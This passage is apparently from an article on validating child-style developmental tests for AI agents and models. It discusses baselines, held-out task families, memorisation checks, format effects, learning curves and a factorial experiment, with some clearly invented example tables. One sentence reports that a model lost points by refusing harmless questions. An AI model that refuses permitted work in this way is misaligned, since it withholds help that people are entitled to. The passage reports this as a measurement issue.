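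A team can publish a table with one row per item instead of reporting an age. This invented example covers four Bayley-style items, each worth up to 2 points. It assumes that the team trained the agent ten times from different random starting points and that five-month-olds took the same virtual version of the items.

| Item | Practised? | Random agent | Trained agent, average (range) | Five-month-olds |
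|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at an object | Yes | 1.2 | 1.9 (1.8–2.0) | 1.9 |
| Finds a hidden block | Yes | 0.5 | 1.4 (0.3–2.0) | 0.4 |
| Finds it after the cups swap | No | 0.3 | 0.4 (0.1–0.6) | 0.1 |
| Remembers three cards | No | 0.2 | 0.2 (0.0–0.5) | 0.0 |
| Total | | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

The agent's total is higher than the babies', but its results on the individual items are less impressive. It looks at objects as reliably as a baby does, learns to find the hidden block in some runs but not others, and has learned nothing that carries over to the items it did not practise. The random agent's total is almost the same as the babies', so a "five-month" score on these four items would mean very little.

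The random agent should have the same body, the same time and the same number of attempts as the trained one. For multiple-choice tests, the chance level is easy to calculate, and a team can also report how much of the distance from guessing to adult performance a model has covered:

(model − guessing) / (adults − guessing).

The small model's corrected overall score is (63.9 − 31.8) / (93.0 − 31.8), or 52%, compared with 91% for GPT-5. Its corrected score is only 11% on the vocabulary test but over 100% on mirror images, so the overall score still needs to be shown with the scores for each test.

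The range across runs matters most when a score is unstable, as the mirror-image score was. A team with enough computing power for only two or three runs should publish all of them, not just the best.

The held-out items should include some close to the practised ones, like subitizing after counting, and some quite different. If the agent fails the close ones, it has probably learned only how to answer a particular question. A team should also state which words and objects the agent has encountered.

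The last column of the table is the hardest to fill, because children must take the agent's version of the test under the same rules. A team without that data can still publish the other columns, but it should leave the last one empty and not give the agent an age.

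## Checking that a score reflects real progress

A team can publish every item, every run and a random agent's results for comparison, and still be wrong about what its agent has learned, because the test may have low *validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability its designers intended. Six checks catch most of these errors. The table starts with the easiest, which takes only a careful reading of the code, and ends with one that needs records from the whole of training.

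| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Look for the milestone in the reward, the body and the world | The designers set the result and report it as development |
| Run a random agent, an untrained network and a short script | The test gives credit for no ability |
| Test on new tasks and in a different body | The agent has learned the exam |
| Change the detail that decides the answer in a published experiment | The model remembers the psychology literature |
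| Ask the same question in another format | An awkward test looks like a missing ability |
| Compare the course of learning with children's | The end point matches but the development does not |

### Goals hidden in the reward or the body

Baby Sophia earned bonuses for touching 5, 10 and 15 parts of its body, so its designers had set wide coverage as a target. A reader can find such cases by comparing the claimed result with each part of the reward. Where the two match, the team should retrain the agent without that part and report whether the behaviour still appears.

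Designers can also build a milestone into the body. In *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, Mohapatra (2026) represented the immaturity of each sense at each age as a fixed filter and trained small networks on the filtered input. The filters alone reproduce the order in which babies' senses mature, which Mohapatra acknowledges is true "by construction". The vision networks also developed a critical period, when experience has an unusually lasting effect, and perceptual narrowing, the loss of distinctions that the learner does not need. These two results are the findings about development, because nobody had built them in. Before training starts, any team could write down which results its design guarantees and which it does not.

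The BabyBench contest closes one of these routes by barring entrants from changing the simulated world unless they can justify the change biologically, according to its *FAQ*. Entrants still write their own rewards, so somebody has to check each one for hidden goals.

### Passing without any ability

A random agent shows what an active body achieves by luck. An untrained network is a useful second comparison, and *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven language and picture tests with data from children and adults, contains an example. One test uses data from babies aged 4, 10 and 14 months who looked at pairs of pictures. *DevBench* uses the differences in their looking time to estimate which things babies treat as alike, and gives a model a higher score the more closely its similarity measurements match those estimates.

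The program that Vong and colleagues trained on one boy's head-camera recordings scored 0.138, the best of nine trained models, and Tan and colleagues suggested that it saw the world more as infants do. But an untrained network with random settings scored 0.246, and two groups of babies, drawn from the 73 in the study, matched each other at only 0.251. The score of 0.138 is therefore no evidence that the boy's recordings made the program more like a baby. The untrained network may have picked up simple features such as colour and contrast, which could also attract a baby's eye.

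Two of the other tests also did not distinguish trained models from an untrained one, so they could not measure progress. On a word-association test, all nine trained models and the untrained network scored exactly 0.495. On a test of whether a change in word order changes the matching picture, the trained models scored between 0.250 and 0.259, and the untrained network scored 0.258.

A short script is the right comparison when a skill is easy to fake. A script that raised the left arm in front of the face and froze would score about 50% for hand regard, much the same as Baby Sophia. Unlike the script, Baby Sophia had to learn what its hand looked like and how to hold it in view, but the score doesn't measure that learning.

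In a well-made test, answers that ignore the input score close to zero. *MarrBench* (2026), which sets classic vision tasks for AI agents, includes a "lazy output" that ignores the content of the picture, and it scored 0.6 out of 100. A traditional image-processing method scored 16.6 on the tasks it could attempt, and the best of ten AI models scored 65.2.

### New tasks and a different body

The virtual toddler that reached an age equivalent of five months had trained on the same items used to test it. The basic remedy is to leave some items out of training, but a single held-out item can be easy or hard by accident, so a family of items gives a more reliable answer.

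Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built such families for large AI models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They gave each one three variants, with different names, wording or layout but the same underlying task, for 544 questions in all. Every model tried every question six times.

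Their strictest score asks whether a model would get a whole family right on four attempts at each question. If a model answered one question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways of choosing four attempts from *c*. With six correct answers this is 1, with five it is 5/15 or 33%, and with four it is 1/15 or 7%. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions. A model that answers three of the questions perfectly and slips once on the other therefore gets 33% for the family, although 23 of its 24 answers were right.

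Researchers could test a developmental agent on a family of related tasks, such as finding a hidden block with different cups, tables and starting positions. If the agent finds the block only under the red cup on the left, it has not learned to find hidden objects in general.

The body should vary as well, because a child's body changes while she learns to use it. A team could train an agent in the six-month version of MIMo and test it in the seven-month version. An immediate drop in performance is not a serious problem if the agent soon recovers the skill, so the team should test it at once and again after an hour's practice. The team should also compare it with a new agent whose only training is the same hour in the new body. The trained agent's lead over the beginner shows how much of the skill carried over.

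### When the model has read the experiment

An agent that learned only in a simulated nursery cannot have read about the experiment with the rod behind the block, unless its caregiver is a language model. But an agent that uses a language model, or a vision network trained on the internet, may well have encountered both the experiment and the correct response.

Models fall back on what they have read. Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to sort the wrong answers by cause. In about 8% of them, the tested model had answered the familiar version of a question and missed the change. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had been altered.

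Researchers can test for memorised knowledge by altering a published experiment so that the correct response changes. In the rod experiment, for example, a tester could make only the top end move and leave the rest of the scene the same, so that "one rod" is no longer the expected response. A model that responds correctly to the published scene but incorrectly to the altered one was probably remembering. If it does equally well on both, memory is a less likely explanation.

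Keeping the questions secret also helps. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. By contrast, BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills from January 2026, mostly uses pictures found by searching the internet for images similar to about 100 examples. Those pictures could have been in a model's training data, though human annotators wrote new questions for them.

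### Missing ability or unsuitable format

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied cognitive science's old distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between people and machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A child who knows a word may not point to its picture because she is tired. Firestone argues that a machine can likewise fail because of some superficial obstacle, and he wants comparisons to be "species-fair".

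The obstacle can be large on BabyVision. *ResVision* (2026) changed only how a program resizes each picture and inspects parts of it, and compared the results with those of the same four models given the pictures directly.

| BabyVision category | Questions | Direct | With *ResVision* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fine differences | 163 | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Recognising patterns | 51 | 64.1% | 90.4% |
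| Spatial perception | 91 | 39.7% | 68.1% |
| Following lines and paths | 83 | 40.0% | 50.7% |

Across all 388 questions, the average rises from about 44% to 72%, so much of the apparent weakness came from how the pictures were presented to the models. The models improved least at following a line through a tangle, which makes it the best candidate for an ability they really lacked.

A model's settings also affect its score. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 8.0% on the strict family measure when it answered without reasoning first and 44.7% at a high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because it refused to answer a few harmless questions, much as some children refuse to cooperate with an examiner.

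The pattern of failures can help separate the two explanations. A model that lacked an ability altogether would tend to fail all four questions in a family. But the best 12 models slipped on only one question, and solved the other three on every attempt, in 61% to 85% of the families where they slipped at all. Different models often failed the same question, though. In one family of spatial problems, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that something about that picture is hard for models of this kind. About half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

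A team could wrongly blame the test format every time its agent fails. To prevent this, it should name the alternative format before seeing any results and run the same controls on it. If the agent fails in every format that a child can manage, and those formats suit the agent's senses and body, the team can reasonably conclude that it lacks the ability. Teams should examine successes just as carefully. When a model solves a visual puzzle by writing a program to measure the picture, it has shown that it can solve the puzzle, but perhaps not that it can see the answer.

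### Why the course of learning matters

Babies begin to watch their own hands in about the second month, do it most in the third, and have mostly stopped by the fifth. Zarifis and colleagues explain that babies start to reach quickly for things they see during the fourth month, and this replaces hand-watching. At the end of training, the agent Baby Sophia still had its left hand in view almost all the time. It had learned the skill, but a doctor would be concerned about a six-month-old who did nothing else.

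To match infants' development, an agent would have to watch its hands more and more, then less as it began to reach. The reason for the decline matters, because designers could produce the same curve by reducing the reward on a schedule. The check for hidden goals would catch this. BabyBench requires entrants to submit the training logs that the software generates, so the organisers can examine the training as well as the finished agent.

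Such curves can be compared with infants' only if both use the same unit of time. Baby Sophia trained on self-touch for 8 million steps. If a simulator runs at 100 steps a second, as SEDRo does, that is 22 hours, or two days of a young child's waking life. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, it is 222 hours, or almost three weeks of waking life. Readers can't compare the agent with a baby unless the paper also reports how long a step lasts.

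Development also shows in the mistakes a learner makes. The main method in *DevBench* compares the whole pattern of responses, not just the number of correct ones. In its vocabulary test, a person hears a word such as "swordfish" and chooses from four pictures, one correct and the others more or less similar to it. Data from 1,780 people, aged three to adult, give the share who chose each picture. A model gives each picture a score *m* for how well it matches the word, and a formula turns these scores into shares:

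*p*ᵢ = e^(β*m*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(β*m*ⱼ).

The number β sets how strongly the model favours its best match. Tan and colleagues choose the β that brings the model closest to the human answers over the whole test, so that a model does not lose points merely for being too confident or too hesitant. The remaining distance for each question is

*D* = Σᵢ *h*ᵢ log(*h*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

where *h*ᵢ is the share of people who chose picture *i*. This is the same divergence that Tinker and colleagues used as a curiosity reward. A distance of zero would mean that the model's shares matched the human ones exactly.

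In this invented example, two models are equally likely to choose the right picture:

| | Swordfish | Shark | Boat | Chair | Distance from children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | |
| Model A | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.007 |
| Model B | 55% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 0.365 |

Model A mistakes a swordfish for a shark, as children do, while Model B mistakes it for a chair. An ordinary accuracy score would be the same for both models.

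On the real vocabulary test, two random halves of the human participants differed by 0.091. The closest model, a version of CLIP, differed from the humans by 0.179, while an untrained network and the program trained on the boy's recordings both differed by 0.740. That program also did no better than the untrained network on a test of sentences, so on these two tests a baby's recordings had not produced anything like a child's pattern of answers. The sentence test used cartoons, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge may put models trained on photographs at a disadvantage.

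Researchers tested one large model, OpenCLIP, at 32 stages of its training. On a vocabulary test, it was most similar to younger children early in training, and to older children and adults later. The result is suggestive, but accuracy and similarity to people were closely correlated on these tests. A half-trained model and a three-year-old may resemble each other mainly because both get many words wrong. The evidence would be more convincing if, at each stage, the model got the same words wrong as children with the same accuracy.

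A better human curve is now available for comparison. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026) combined data from many studies and found that children get steadily better at recognising words from infancy to age five, and that this improvement is closely related to their early vocabulary. A program that recognised almost nothing for most of its training and then almost everything would not fit that curve. The comparison needs care because an average over many children can be smooth even when individual children progress in jumps.

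Reducing all this to one number brings back the problem of the total score. The BabyLM contest, for example, publishes a "Human-like Average". *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) presents a small language model that starts with information from a vision network. An extended version had the highest average of any entry, 12.19, while the same kind of model without the visual start scored 0.61. But the gain came largely from one component, which concerns the age at which children acquire words.

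### Models that never had a childhood

The leading AI models are the hardest case for using child tests to measure general ability, because they acquired their abilities in a completely different order from children. BabyVision seemed at first to show that these models were far less capable than adults. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, tested 11 leading models on puzzles such as mazes, matching shadows and counting stacked blocks. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. No model counted more than about a fifth of the block stacks correctly, while the adults got all of them right.

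The comparison with children is weaker than it sounds. The children took a shorter, 20-question version of the test during a 45-minute class, and each of the four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) had only 20 children, all from one school. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four questions. It was the only model that consistently scored above the three-year-olds.

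Later models have almost caught up with the adults. The model card for Moonshot's *Kimi K3* gives these results for models that could write and run Python code while they worked:

| Test-taker | BabyVision score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with Python | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5, with Python | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3, with Python | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Python | 88.9% |
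| Claude Fable 5, with Python | 90.5% |
| Adults | 94.1% |

Python lets a model enlarge part of a picture or count its pixels, so these scores reflect both visual ability and programming. Even so, the models improved a lot without an infancy, which weakens the January result as evidence that they needed one to master basic visual tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) gives a more detailed profile of current models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strict measure, which requires every attempt at all four questions in a family to succeed, they averaged 86%, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, often by misjudging a position or miscounting by one.

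There is no equivalent human figure for the 86%. Four people answered the first question in each family, once each, and 90.8% of their answers were right. If people's slips were independent, only 68% of people would get four such questions right in a row (0.908⁴). The best models are therefore probably no less reliable than a person working quickly with pen and paper, but their errors occur in odd places.

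People did worst on mathematics and reasoning (76% and 77%) and best on pictures (84%). Models did the reverse, scoring 98% on mathematics and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Some of this unevenness comes from the design. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the questions are not a fair sample of simple tasks, and the human figures include questions that were later dropped. Even so, the models' weaknesses are clearly different from those of a young or slow human.

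Using child tests to measure an agent's progress assumes that an agent that passes the harder items can also pass the easier ones. Children who pass the harder Bayley items nearly always pass the easier ones, but this pattern doesn't hold for models. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has reached gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university students, yet leading models can still miscount the keys on a ring. We therefore can't infer from a model's programming skill that it sees as well as a toddler, or from its failure on a toddler-level task that it programs poorly.

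Even among similar models, success in one area may be a weak predictor of success in another. *MarrBench* ranked ten models separately on each family of vision tasks and found an average rank correlation of only 0.30 between families. A model that beats another on one family also beats it on a second about 65% of the time, when 50% would mean no connection.

For a machine, child tests work as a list of separate abilities, not as a scale. A low score on counting or following lines is useful to someone who plans to put the model in a kitchen robot. The tests can also expose gaps that harder exams miss, so they are worth keeping. But how far a machine gets through them doesn't show how general its ability is, and it can pass the most advanced tests without passing the easier ones first.

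### An experiment to test the case itself

None of these checks shows whether infant-like experience makes an agent more capable. For that, researchers need to change the experience and keep everything else the same. Three features can vary independently in one experiment:

- The learner acts, or it receives a recording of another agent's life.
- The caregiver responds to the agent, or plays back behaviour recorded in another agent's home.
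- Experience comes in an infant's order, or the same experience comes in shuffled order.

This gives eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), which researchers call the cells of a *factorial* experiment. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Each agent gets 1,000 waking hours in a MIMo nursery, which is three months at 4,000 waking hours a year. If it chooses ten actions a second, that is 36 million steps (1,000 × 3,600 × 10). Every agent uses the same learning program, with the same memory and the same number of updates, so that an agent learning from a recording cannot study it 400 times while the others go through their experience once.

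Each replayed learner receives the complete recorded life of one acting agent, including touch, body position and the commands sent to the muscles. In the replayed cells with a responsive caregiver, the caregiver was responding to the recorded agent, so the learner hears well-timed speech that answers someone else, like a child overhearing a conversation.

An agent that acts cannot experience individual moments in random order, so the team could shuffle longer blocks of time. They could divide the 1,000 hours into 40 blocks of 25 hours, each with its own eyesight, strength and scenes, and shuffle the blocks. An agent with shuffled experience might be strong and sharp-sighted in its first block and almost helpless in its second, but over its whole life it would have the same mixture of conditions as the other agents.

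Ten runs in each cell make 80 agents. At MIMo's default speed on an ordinary PC, 1,000 simulated hours take 29 days, so the 40 acting agents would need 40 PCs for about a month. Learning would require additional computing.

Before training starts, a separate team should write 40 held-out tests covering movement, objects, people and words. Agents trained on replayed experience have never moved a limb, so testing them on reaching right away would measure their lack of practice. Half the tests should therefore need only looking or prediction, and every agent should get the same ten hours of practice with its body before taking the other half. The team should also repeat the tests with the agents in an older body. Scores could be scaled so that 0 is the performance of a random agent and 100 is that of an agent trained directly on the test.

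Here is one possible set of results:

| Experience | Caregiver | Infant order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Responsive | 46 | 40 |
| Acting | Recorded | 34 | 30 |
| Replayed | Responsive | 33 | 29 |
| Replayed | Recorded | 31 | 27 |

Agents that act average 37.5 points and those that replay recordings average 30, so acting adds 7.5 points. Infant order adds 4.5. The most informative comparison is between the caregiver's effects in the two groups, since a responsive caregiver adds 11 points for agents that act but only 2 for those that replay. In this invented case, the benefit comes from having somebody respond to the learner itself. If the caregiver had added the same amount in both groups, the better explanation would be that responsive caregivers produce better recordings, and an engineer could train agents on those recordings instead of raising them.

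Each cell needs several runs. If scores within a cell typically vary by 8 points between runs, the 4.5-point effect of order has a standard error of 1.8 with ten runs per cell, so it would probably be real. With three runs per cell, the standard error is 3.3, and the same effect could easily be due to chance. If all eight averages were within a point or two of each other, none of the three features would have mattered much for this learner in this nursery. It would then be worth trying a second learning program before drawing a wider conclusion.

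Several published studies each test one of the three features. Held and Hein compared kittens that moved themselves with kittens that were carried past the same sights. Kuhl and colleagues compared live tutors with recorded ones, but in separate experiments. Sheybani and colleagues varied the order of the babies' videos used to train networks that could not act. The study by Zarifis and colleagues is closest to the design, because its simulated infants had equal training and differed only in the order and variety of their starting poses. But they ran each kind of training once, every agent acted, and there was no caregiver. The simulated adult that now holds MIMo is a start towards a caregiver, but building one that responds to what the infant does would take more work.
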